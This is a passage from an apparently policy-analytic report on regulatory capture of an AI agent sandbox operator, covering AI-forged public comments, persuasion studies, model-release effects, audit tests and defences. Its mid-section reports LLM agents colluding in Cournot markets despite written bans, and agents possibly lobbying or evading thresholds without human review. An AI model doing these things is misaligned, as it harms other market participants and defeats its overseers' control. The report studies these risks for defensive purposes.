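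It isn't clear how much of this work AI did. After the newspaper's story ran, CiviClick's chief executive said AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though clients were using the tool in others. He had earlier described "grueling" outreach to more than half a million people. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, credited the platform with turning the tide, but in a sponsored interview, and almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules. Agency insiders did think the emails had influenced the board. Klink did not answer questions about the campaign's cost or who paid for it, so the case can't be used to check the $15,000 figure below.

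The agency's cybersecurity staff asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them, though CiviClick's chief executive suggested that they might have forgotten. Five replies are statistically consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the letters being unauthorized.

The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article, describes two similar cases. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an industry group used a platform called Speak4 to send dozens of comments against clean air rules, and ten of the supposed senders said the comments were forged. In North Carolina, some people denied sending CiviClick messages in support of a gas pipeline. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary from the Society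 of Environmental Journalists, reports that officials elsewhere have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, but it does not mention AI. Together, these cases are better evidence that a few people can now easily make a position look widely held than that language models wrote the comments.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether models were better than skilled people at changing an individual's mind. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

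The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. After 43 of these debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them see what the model would have said in their place, the models still led by 4.1 points.

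In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and participants could barely tell which claims were false. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

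In a sandbox, the closest counterpart is a token vote. The five large deployers needed 667 small deployers to reach a two-thirds majority, and their agents could talk to all 4,000 in the week before the vote, leaving little time for the effect to fade. The result probably carries over less well to a company's board. The participants were strangers who had agreed to take part, whereas directors know which deployer is talking to them, have staff to check its claims and can end the conversation. Everyone in a board meeting also talks at human speed.

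### The model sandbox with a $15,000 campaign

The next table repeats the earlier calculations with the price cut to a tenth. The gains and losses from the higher cap and Olson's condition for acting alone stay the same.

| | Campaign at $150,000 | Campaign at $15,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside value at which one large deployer would act alone | $62.5 million | $6.25 million |
| Inside value at which one small deployer would act alone | $50 billion | $5 billion |
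| Balance a deployer needs to act alone | $7.5 million | $750,000 |
| With $100 million inside: chance of success a lone large deployer needs to break even | 62.5% | 6.25% |
| With $100 million inside: chance that nobody campaigns if the five decide separately | 56% | 3% |
| With $100 million inside: small deployers who must give their whole $300 stake to cover the cost | 500 | 50 |

Small deployers would benefit if agents also cut the cost of reaching each owner from $20 to $2. Contacting all 4,000 and paying for the campaign would then take $23,000, equal to the full stakes of 77 deployers instead of 767. But each deployer would still have a reason to let others pay, since its entire $300 stake would cover only 2% of the cost of the campaign itself. The campaign would have to cost less than $300 before one of them would defend the cap alone.

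The large deployers could already afford a campaign, but now they can try more often, because the old budget of $150,000 buys ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time, and the small deployers would have to notice and resist all ten. Edinburgh Worldwide lost its third vote in much this way.

Lobbying changes most for mid-sized firms. A firm with $1 million in the sandbox used to need seven partners of its own size to pay for a campaign, and could now pay for one alone. An operator that relied on having many moderate balances and no very large ones loses most of that protection.

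Cheap agents reduce the cost of making a case to the operator, but not the payment it may also want for the harm it cares about, as in Grossman and Helpman's formula. A large deployer that acts alone and pays both can afford to influence an operator whose weight on everyone's welfare, *a*, is at most 0.09 when a campaign costs $150,000, and at most 0.225 when it costs $15,000. If all five act together, the limit rises only from 1.05 to about 1.19. Nay makes a similar reservation about Congress, where campaign donations arguably count for more than anything a model can write.

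Hackenburg and colleagues write that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. It could also favour whoever can pay for the strongest models, or the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. An operator modelled on the Agentic AI Foundation would have several suppliers on its board, so small deployers might draft their objections with a model owned by a firm that is voting against them. In the numerical model, lower prices help groups with many members organize, but they help groups with few members sooner.

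### What false identities do to a headcount

Small deployers each have little money, but there are many of them, so they benefit when an operator considers how many deployers take each side. Suppose that 200 of the 4,000 write to object to the higher cap and nobody writes in favour. One large deployer's agents then send 2,000 letters of support under other people's names. An operator that takes the letters at face value will count ten to one in favour. If it suspects forgery and ignores all mass mail, it also discards the 200 genuine objections, while the large deployer can still telephone the board. The large deployer therefore gains in both cases, provided nobody traces the letters back to it.

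A deployer can do this with invented people or with the names of real ones. The California letters used the names of real residents, so an identity check that confirmed only that each sender existed would have let them through. A deployer can also write in from each of its agents' accounts without forging anything. Operators may have no rule against any of these methods. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결*, the air district's spokeswoman said that no clear rule excluded automatically generated comments.

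False identities add no voting power when votes are weighted by token balance, because a holder with 12% of the tokens has 12% of the votes however many accounts it uses. They are most dangerous to operators that consult their users informally, or that give each account one vote to protect small holders.

### Changing the rules by releasing a model

Rules can also shift in one side's favour without anyone asking for a change. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows how, using a game between two traders, Alice and Bob, and a regulator. Each trader chooses one of the available language models to deal for them. The regulator chooses the market's rules to make the outcome as fair, or as efficient, as possible.

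The payoffs come from GLEE, an existing collection of 80,100 simulated games among 13 models. In some games the traders divide a sum that shrinks with delay, in others they haggle over a price, and in others a seller describes a product whose quality the buyer can't see. Depending on the game, the regulator has 8 or 12 possible sets of rules, which vary in what the traders know about each other, how they may communicate and how long the game can last.

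For each set of rules, Shapira and colleagues look up what Alice and Bob would earn with every pair of models. They then find the Nash equilibria, the choices from which neither trader would gain by switching models alone, and score them by the regulator's measure. When the traders divide a sum and Alice gets a share *p*, fairness is

1 − 4(*p* − 0.5)²,

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one trader takes everything. The regulator picks the rules with the highest score. Then one more model becomes available, and everybody chooses again.

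In their worked example, the rules differ in whether each trader knows how fast the sum loses value for the other.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice earns | Bob earns | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the release, patience private | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After the release, if the rules stayed the same | Gemini 1.5 Pro (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
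| After the release, patience known to both | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

The regulator compares the last two rows and changes the rules, since 0.990 is better than 0.976. Nobody uses Gemini 1.5 Pro under the new rules, but its release still raises Alice's earnings and lowers Bob's, because the regulator had to plan for what Alice would do with it. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

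They repeated the exercise for every possible release, 53,079 for each combination of game and objective. Often one trader gained and the other lost, and up to about three in ten of those cases were Poisoned Apples. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best available.

Poisoned Apples became more common when the regulator could ban one model. Their share rose from 25.0% to 40.6% when a fairness-minded regulator oversaw the division of a sum, and it rose in every other combination too. Being able to choose bans as well as rules gives the regulator more options, so its best choices before and after a release can differ more, and its best response may be to ban a model other than the one released. The effect declined only when the regulator could ban many models.

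This result comes from a simulation with only two traders and models from 2024 and early 2025. The simulated regulator knows every payoff in advance, which no operator does. Shapira and colleagues add each model in turn, so the releases in the data do not come from a trader trying to win.

Applying the effect to withdrawals is an inference, but it could work as follows. An operator approves each large withdrawal by hand. A developer then releases a model that writes applications reviewers can't distinguish from honest ones. The operator expects large deployers to use the model, so it replaces approvals with a flat cap of 6%, the safest rule it has left. The model goes unused because there are no more applications to write, but large deployers can now withdraw money faster than the reviewers used to allow, and an investigator might find no letters or meetings behind the change.

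### Would agents form a lobby themselves?

With only a few sellers, language models seem able to hold back output to keep prices high, which Olson thought a competitive industry could not do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of two firms selling two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and prices fall as total output rises. The agents could see past results but not talk to each other. They colluded by dividing the market, with each firm specializing in one product.

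The researchers ran 90 trials under each of three regimes. With no rules against collusion, 50% of the trials ended in what they classed as severe collusion. With a written ban in the agents' instructions, 44.4% did, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average than without the ban. Under the third regime, a public document set out the offences and penalties, and a program watched the market and issued warnings, suspensions and fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of trials.

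To deter collusion, the chance of a penalty times its size must be at least the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $100 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty must be at least $400. The threat alone was rarely enough, since 81 of the 90 trials had at least one sanction.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found collusion in larger markets too. Prices sometimes reached 200% of the competitive level (their abstract says 200% above it, which would be triple). The models' poor arithmetic doesn't explain this well, because the same models competed effectively against opponents programmed to play the textbook strategy. When firms differed in size, the medium and large ones held back output, while some small ones produced at least as much as they would have under competition. Olson would have expected larger firms to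 bear the burden of restraint for smaller ones. Forcing only the few largest firms to respond competitively brought prices back down.

These experiments make it more plausible that the agents of five large deployers would stop waiting for one another to pay for a lobbying campaign, but they don't show that agents would start one. A Cournot agent colludes by producing less, which raises its profit almost at once, and its partner can see from the market's results whether it has kept to the pattern. Lobbying means spending money now on an uncertain rule change, and the other deployers may never learn who paid. The agents in these experiments also had no operator to petition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fixed their rules before each trial, so an agent could obey or break them but could not argue for lower fines. In a sandbox, the operator that would punish collusion is also the one being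 lobbied, and a private message to its staff would not show up in prices or quantities.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists agent populations that "capture shared infrastructure" among its failures of concern. It notes that once several organizations put agents into a shared environment, no single organization can control the whole. A deployer could therefore forbid its own agents to lobby and still find other deployers' agents lobbying.

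Lobbying might also begin without any deployer deciding on it. An agent told to maximize the return on a $12 million balance, and permitted to spend, could work out that the cap costs $240,000 a year and a campaign costs $15,000. Nay warned in 2023 that firms would have reasons to supervise such work less and less, and that policy could drift as a result even if no AI system had goals of its own. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent as well as action by the industry, and intent would be hard to establish if nobody at the firm had read the agent's letter before it went out.

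## Telling capture from a good argument for looser rules

An operator that raises its withdrawal cap from 2% to 10% a month may have given in to its largest deployers, or it may have had a good reason. Each large deployer gains $240,000 a year in both cases, so the gain doesn't show which happened.

Stigler thought researchers could identify capture by looking at who gains from a rule, and told them to work out the rule's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find them. Carpenter and Moss use a murder inquiry to criticise careless claims of capture. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrel a few days before the father was murdered, detectives would want to talk to the son, but the quarrel alone wouldn't convict him.

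### Three tests

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who claims capture to say what the public interest requires, in a way that evidence or argument could overturn. The claimant must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, the claimant must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

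To apply the first test to a sandbox, an auditor has to turn the operator's stated purpose into a standard that a rule could fail. "The cap keeps the market healthy" is no use, because any cap would satisfy it. A much better standard would be "a small deployer that takes a week to react to a rumour should get back at least 95% of its balance". The auditor should set the standard before looking at who gained from the rule change, and base it on documents that predate the change. If the operator rewrote its purpose in the same month as its cap, the auditor should ask why.

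The second test compares the new rule with the old one under present conditions. It can also catch an operator that left its rules unchanged, because a 2% cap protects less once the sandbox has grown too large for its outside buyers.

The third test is the hardest. On this account, an industry captures a rule only if it knowingly pushes the rule away from the public interest. A deployer that sincerely believed the cap hurt everyone would not meet that condition, even if it lobbied hard and was wrong. The best evidence of intent would be the deployer's own estimate of what small holders stood to lose, which an operator will rarely see. Carpenter and Moss think the board that kept new airlines out of the American market comes closest to passing all three tests, but even there they call proof of industry action and intent elusive.

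The definition of capture covers only consistent or repeated shifts, so a single change to the cap can be evidence of capture but does not prove it.

Some well-known claims of capture are not supported by the evidence. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of Moss and Carpenter's book, discusses the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to give broadcasters more of the spectrum. Later writers commonly attributed the refusal to the quiet influence of existing stations, which would have faced more competitors if the spectrum had been expanded. Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure and showed that every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, supported the decision. An auditor of a sandbox should find out what small deployers wanted when a disputed decision was made.

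In another chapter, Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of a complex industry may have to rely on the industry for information, and that their policies will then seem to favour it even if the regulators are pursuing the public interest. A sandbox operator may be in this position, because the large deployers know best how their agents would behave in a run.

### How much protection survives

Moss and Carpenter use a short formula to separate weak capture, where the bent rule is still better than no rule, from strong capture, where it isn't. Let B be the benefits of the rule, K its costs and C the damage from capture. The rule is worth having if B − K reaches some minimum, which can be set at zero here. Capture is strong when

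B − K − C < 0.

Suppose that, compared with no cap, the 2% cap in the model sandbox prevents $5 million a year in run losses and outside harm, and costs deployers $3 million a year because they can't use their money. Both figures are invented for this example. The cap's net value is $2 million a year. Raising it to 10% reduces total welfare by $1 million a year, so the looser cap is still worth $1 million a year and any capture is weak. If the 2% cap prevented only $3.5 million of harm, its net value would be $500,000. The same $1 million loss would then make the 10% cap worse than no cap, and capture would be strong.

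Strong capture doesn't require complete control by industry, because the formula measures the damage to the public. An industry could dictate a rule that still did some good, and a small distortion could ruin a rule that was barely useful.

Exemptions may be the more likely route to strong capture in a sandbox. If all five large deployers get a 10% limit while the published cap stays at 2%, they can sell $6 million in the first month of a run and take all the good offers. The small deployers can withdraw only $200 each a month, whereas with no cap they could at least leave.

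Strong capture may justify replacing both a rule and the body that runs it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior replaced the Minerals Management Service, which had overseen offshore drilling. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency found that voters and elected legislators, as well as the industry, had pushed it to favour drilling. Replacing an agency does little about such pressure unless the new agency is given different instructions.

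### When the staff come to agree

James Kwak's term "cultural capture" describes regulators who advance an industry's agenda without being paid to, because they have absorbed its view of the world and sincerely believe they are serving the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes Kwak as saying that regulators are more likely to adopt positions from people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks, and people they perceive to have higher status.

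A sandbox operator's risk staff may well have trained with the deployers' engineers and still meet them at conferences. These ties could change a single estimate. Suppose the staff have always assumed that small deployers would lose 5% a year in runs under a 10% cap. After a year of friendly technical discussions, they adopt the large deployers' estimate of 1% without any new data. Each small deployer now appears to gain $100 a year from the looser cap instead of losing $300. Total welfare appears to rise by $600,000 a year, so an honest board would approve the change.

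Carpenter and Moss apply the same tests to such cases. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and results from firms' deliberate efforts to shape opinion for private benefit. If engineers share assumptions because they attended the same universities, that would not count. But an operator can ask why its estimate fell from 5% to 1% without first settling who is to blame.

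### What studies of AI policy found

Wei and colleagues list 15 ways industry can influence the people who make American AI policy. They interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about which ones AI companies use. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting, or steering attention toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, and ten named academic capture. Nine named information management, in which companies choose what regulators get to know. Seven named the influence of status, and seven named the capture of news media.

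These numbers show how many interviewees mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviewees' listed backgrounds don't include industry, so companies did not get to explain their conduct. The study is useful as a guide to where to look, and it suggests that meeting logs alone would miss a lot. A company can set the agenda by deciding which risks get measured, long before anyone proposes a rule. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise.

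Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

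The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but 3% of the Reuters articles, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers had built their collection around regulation and capture, so it contained more of both. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

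Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms have on regulation. Some of what they count would need further evidence to pass Carpenter and Moss's tests. For example, they count cases where a government repeats industry's arguments, but the government may have thought the arguments were right. A count of news articles also misses whatever reporters never learned about, which in a private sandbox could be nearly everything.

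A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), gathered 13,698 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Dropping mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, sorted the sources into research, legal material, government documents and websites, and compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

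Companies cited relatively few sources in these comments, although earlier researchers had warned that AI companies could use their advantage in information to sway regulators. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did in comments of the same length. About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Only 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 companies, accounted for 54.8% of the self-citations.

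Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They couldn't measure whether the citations in the comments influenced anyone, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Companies may also save their best information for private conversations, which would not appear in the data. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies, so an operator that read only individual deployers' letters could miss the most carefully argued case for a looser cap.

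### Records to keep and signs to check

An operator can observe much more about its own decisions than these researchers could observe about governments. Most of the channels below come from the two lists of mechanisms. Drafting is a part of advocacy that is listed separately here, and Wei and colleagues count exceptions for particular companies as an outcome of capture, not a mechanism. The records and signs are inferences about what would reveal each channel in a sandbox.

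| Channel | Record the operator should keep | Sign that deserves a closer look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advocacy and private meetings | every contact with a deployer or its agents about withdrawals, with date and subject | the published reasons for a change leave out several meetings |
| Drafting | each version of a rule, with its author | the final wording matches a deployer's unpublished text |
| Agenda-setting | every proposal from staff, including those the board never discussed | proposals to loosen reach the board and proposals to tighten do not |
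| Information management | the source of every figure in the risk estimate | the only source for run losses is a firm that would gain |
| Academic capture | who paid for the outside studies that the operator used | large deployers paid for all of them |
| Revolving door | staff members' previous and next employers, and any stakes in deployers | an analyst approves an exemption and soon joins the firm that received it |
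| Exceptions in enforcement | every request for an exemption, with the decision and reason | a reason works for large firms but not for small ones |
| Recruiting small firms as allies | who wrote and paid for small deployers' letters | the letters repeat a large deployer's phrases |

None of these signs proves capture. A deployer may have supplied the best draft, and letters that share phrases may come from people who genuinely agree. If agents can write such letters with little effort, the record of who sent them matters more than how many arrive. Two auditors could follow Birhane and colleagues' procedure, assessing the file separately and reporting how often they disagreed before they discussed it.

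An auditor should compare drafts rather than rely on the operator's account of whom it listened to. Alexander Love's study of 854 American federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they go on to reject.

Exemption approval rates should be compared between similar requests. Suppose an operator approved six of eight requests from large deployers (75%) and 30 of 200 from small ones (15%). Different evidence could explain the gap. Suppose all eight large deployers' requests included supplier contracts showing why they needed the money, but only 40 of the small deployers' requests did. If all 30 small-deployer approvals went to those 40, the approval rate for requests with contracts was 75% in both groups. The operator may still want to make its paperwork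 easier, but it didn't favour large firms over small ones with the same evidence.

A deployer's withdrawals before and after a cap is raised don't show that it obtained the change improperly. A deployer that took out the full 2% every month before the change wanted a higher cap, and one that takes out 10% on the first day afterwards is using what it asked for. Actions that make sense only with advance knowledge are stronger evidence. For example, a firm might buy accounts holding $1 million for $900,000 the week before the announcement. If the discount on accounts then shrinks from 10% to 2%, the firm has made $80,000. An operator that logs withdrawals but not transfers of ownership would miss this.

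### Two ways from 2% to 10%

Suppose the operator of the model sandbox adopted its 2% cap to protect small holders from runs, and holds a reserve of ordinary money to buy the sandbox's currency at full price. In the earlier example, outside buyers take $6 million a month at close to full price. Under a 10% cap, up to $10 million can leave each month, so the reserve must cover the other $4 million. A complete run would last ten months and require a $40 million reserve.

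In one version of events, the reserve tripled from $15 million to $45 million over the past year, and the board then raised the cap. The reserve can now cover a complete run. Small deployers' expected losses in runs fall from 5% of their balances to almost nothing, and each gains $200 a year from faster withdrawals. If the harm to outsiders also falls, the new rule serves the purpose of the old one and the change fails the second test. In that case the operator has not been captured, even if all five large deployers lobbied for the change.

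The auditor still has to check the argument. A reserve that tripled from $2 million to $6 million would cover only six weeks of the shortfall, so the increase proves nothing by itself. The auditor should also consider the outside buyers, because if a scare cut their purchases to $3 million a month, the $45 million would run out in the seventh month. Finally, the auditor should ask whether the operator would lower the cap again if the reserve shrank. If it would not, the reserve may have been an excuse for raising the cap.

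In the other version, the reserve stayed at $15 million and the board raised the cap after three private meetings with large deployers. The change passes the second test, because small deployers lose $300 a year each and outsiders lose $1 million in total, while the five large deployers gain. The meetings show that the large deployers had contact with the board, but not what they asked for, what they knew about the harm, or whether they changed the board's mind.

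The operator's records could settle this. If they show that the risk staff proposed a 10% cap two months before the first meeting, the idea did not come from the meetings. The case for capture would be much stronger if the staff had recommended keeping the 2% cap, the deployers had brought their own draft to the second meeting, and the board had adopted its wording. A deployer's memo estimating the small holders' losses would be strong evidence of intent.

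The meetings alone are weak evidence of capture, as an example with invented probabilities illustrates. Suppose one in five changes like this results from capture. Suppose also that three private meetings precede 90% of captured changes and 60% of honest ones, since operators talk to their largest customers anyway. Learning about the meetings then raises the probability of capture only from 20% to 27%. If the final rule also contains a deployer's unpublished wording, which happens in 50% of captured changes and 5% of honest ones, the probability rises to 79%. This calculation treats the two signs as independent, so 79% is too high if deployers that get meetings are also more likely to bring drafts.

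### Mistakes in both directions

If an auditor wrongly finds capture in the first version, the operator could restore the 2% cap. Deployers would then lose access to $2 million of their own money a year, including $800,000 that belongs to small deployers. Staff might also stop meeting deployers for fear of suspicion, and so know less.

Some accusations of capture serve the accuser. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses that phrase for industry groups that complain of capture to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies' accusations about AI policy. Large deployers could claim that lenders inside the sandbox had obtained the 2% cap to keep borrowers' money from leaving. The claim might be true, so the auditor should apply the same tests to the tight cap. There are also serious general arguments against keeping old rules. *Law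 Proofing the Future* points out that procedure can make rules so hard to update that they fall behind the technology they govern. A deployer that makes this argument about a cap from the sandbox's first year may be right, even if it would benefit from a looser one.

Missing a real case of capture costs the model sandbox $1 million a year in total welfare, and small deployers lose even more. So an operator should need much less evidence to review a decision than to accuse anyone. If an independent review costs $20,000 and would reverse a harmful change in time to save a year's losses, it is worth paying for when the chance of harm exceeds 2%. Carpenter and Moss set their high standard mainly for scholars, and accept that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to decide on inconclusive data.

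The tests' result is least satisfying when no one lobbied. Suppose the board raises the cap because it expects the five large deployers to leave otherwise. The deployers have said nothing, perhaps because they are powerful enough not to need to. Small deployers lose the same $300 a year. The change passes the first two tests but fails the third, so it isn't capture. Wei and colleagues similarly exclude outcomes that arise without industry influence, even if industry benefits.

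An auditor can still look for signs of the operator's fear. The board's papers might include an estimate of the $72,000 in fees that the operator would lose in the first year if all five deployers left, but no estimate of the losses from a run. The auditor should also check whether the deployers really did nothing. If one of them opened an account with a rival sandbox and made sure the operator heard about it, that was an action, and probably intentional. If there is no evidence that the deployers acted, the accurate finding is that the operator weakened its protection of small holders because it depends on large ones. That finding involves no accusation against the deployers, but it is reason enough to reconsider the cap.

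## Rules and structures that make capture harder

An operator can set up most of its defences at launch, when no deployer has a large balance and no particular deployer has reason to object to a strict rule. Some defences require the operator to give up almost nothing at that stage, while others require it to give up income or control. No operator is known to have tried them on a market of AI agents, so the evidence comes from central banks, investment funds, insurance regulation and an online game.

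### A withdrawal schedule tied to the reserve

A board that chooses the cap afresh every year gives large deployers a fresh reason to lobby it every year. It could instead publish a formula at launch and let the cap follow from it. For the model sandbox, the formula needs V, the reserve R of ordinary money with which the operator buys the inside currency at full price, and D, the amount that outside buyers would still take each month in a bad scare. If every account withdraws the maximum, a cap of *c* empties the sandbox in 1/*c* months. Buyers take D/*c* in that time and the reserve has to cover the rest, so the highest safe cap is

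*c* = D / (V − R).

Suppose D is $2 million, a third of what buyers took in the earlier rumour example. The formula then gives the present cap of 2% with no reserve, 3.3% with a reserve of $40 million, and 10% with a reserve of $80 million. A large deployer that wants a 10% cap would then have to campaign for a bigger reserve, which would also protect small deployers.

The weak point is D, because nobody knows it before a scare. If the staff agree to raise their estimate of D from $2 million to $4 million, the cap doubles to 4% without any reserve, and the five large deployers gain $600,000 a year. Few small deployers would notice that a technical dispute about outside demand affected their money. The operator could define D as the lowest monthly demand in the past five years, but a new sandbox has no such record.

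A published threshold can also start a run. American rules adopted in 2014 let some money market funds charge a fee or suspend withdrawals once the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020 investors pulled money out faster from funds that were close to that threshold, as Lei Li and three co-authors showed in 2021, and in 2023 the SEC removed the link between the threshold and the fees and suspensions. In the model, a fall in the reserve from $40 million to $20 million would cut the cap from 3.3% to 2.5%, and anyone who expected the cut would withdraw first. Basing the cap on the reserve's average over the past year would reduce this incentive.

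Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, and recommend hidden triggers that change over time, as in financial audits. Hidden triggers are useful for detecting abuse, but a hidden withdrawal rule would give staff back the discretion that the formula was meant to remove. An operator could publish the cap and keep secret only what prompts it to inspect an account.

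Argentina shows that a government can break a promise even after writing it into law. From 1991, Argentine law fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to back its money with reserves. In September 2001, as people withdrew their deposits, another law declared bank deposits untouchable. In December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week, and in January 2002 it abandoned the peg.

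### Slow amendment and double approval

An operator can make its formula harder to change by requiring several approvals. Suppose a risk committee and the board must both vote for a looser cap, then both vote for it again a year later. If each of the four votes costs as much to win as the single vote did before, a campaign costs $600,000.

| | One vote, $150,000 | Four votes, $600,000 | Four votes, with AI agents cutting the cost to $60,000 |
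| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside value at which one large deployer would act alone | $62.5 million | $250 million | $25 million |
| Inside value at which all five could cover the cost | $12.5 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Balance a deployer needs to act alone | $7.5 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Fewest of the five who could cover the cost when V is $100 million | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At $100 million, the extra votes turn the five from a privileged group into an intermediate one. They still clear $600,000 a year if they all join in, so the procedure protects better against a lone firm than against an association. Cheap AI lobbying could cancel the benefit of the extra votes altogether.

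The year's wait may do more than the cost to prevent capture. Even under the 2% cap, a small deployer that sees the first vote as a warning can withdraw 24% of its balance before the second. The wait also makes it impractical to win with borrowed votes. The Beanstalk attacker needed its borrowed tokens only briefly, and nobody would lend them on the same terms for a year.

Operators will want exceptions to slow procedures, because a real emergency can't wait a year. Lobbyists will then describe their requests as emergencies. A rule that emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless both bodies confirm them would partly address this. The second body's approval adds little protection if the same people sit on both bodies, or if both depend on the same five firms for their income.

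### Separating the rule-setter from the fees

Politicians can gain from cheap credit before an election, while the inflation it causes comes later. Many countries have therefore let a central bank set interest rates, with officials who serve long terms and can't easily lose their jobs over their decisions. A company that earns fees on deposits is similarly tempted to loosen its withdrawal cap now. If a separate body with its own budget sets the cap, the $72,000 in fees that the company would lose in the first year of a walkout doesn't affect that body's decision.

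Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence was also linked to lower inflation in rich countries, but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the rate at which governors lost their jobs was a much better guide to inflation. This suggests checking how many of a sandbox operator's risk chiefs have left early before relying on its charter as evidence of independence.

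Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that low inflation comes from a financial sector that opposes inflation, not from central bank independence. That sector, in the countries that have one, defends both low inflation and the central bank that delivers it. If he was right, small deployers could not count on an independent rule-setter in a sandbox. The large deployers are the powerful group there and want a looser rule, so nobody strong would defend the rule-setter when they asked for its abolition.

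A sandbox could easily copy the arrangement Britain adopted in 1997, in which the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates. The Bank's governor must write an open letter when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. A sandbox's charter could set the target, such as the auditor's 95% recovery standard for small deployers that react late, and a separate body would choose the cap and explain every miss in public.

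That body also has to be independent of the deployers. In the United States, member banks elect six of the nine directors of each regional Federal Reserve Bank. After the financial crisis, Congress barred the three directors who represent the banks from voting on the regional bank's president. Wei and colleagues recommend independent streams of funding for work on AI policy. The same reasoning favours an endowment here over a levy on balances, which would raise less money whenever a large deployer left.

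Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, applies the separation of powers directly to agents, with different bodies to write rules, carry out tasks and judge the results. He claims that this prevents capture by keeping overseers in separate institutions from those they oversee. However, a deployer could still offer an overseer a job. The proposal is a working paper from a foundation with its own token.

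### Limits on concentrated power

Olson's condition suggests keeping each balance too small to pay for a campaign. Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any agent, group of agents or owner of agents from gathering an outsized amount of power and computing capacity within the sandbox, though they give no figure for "outsized". They would inspect entities that seek excessive power more closely, tax dangerous accumulation, and adapt methods that sociologists use to find powerful people in social networks. They mainly fear that a group of agents could become strong enough to resist correction, but they are also concerned about economic inequality.

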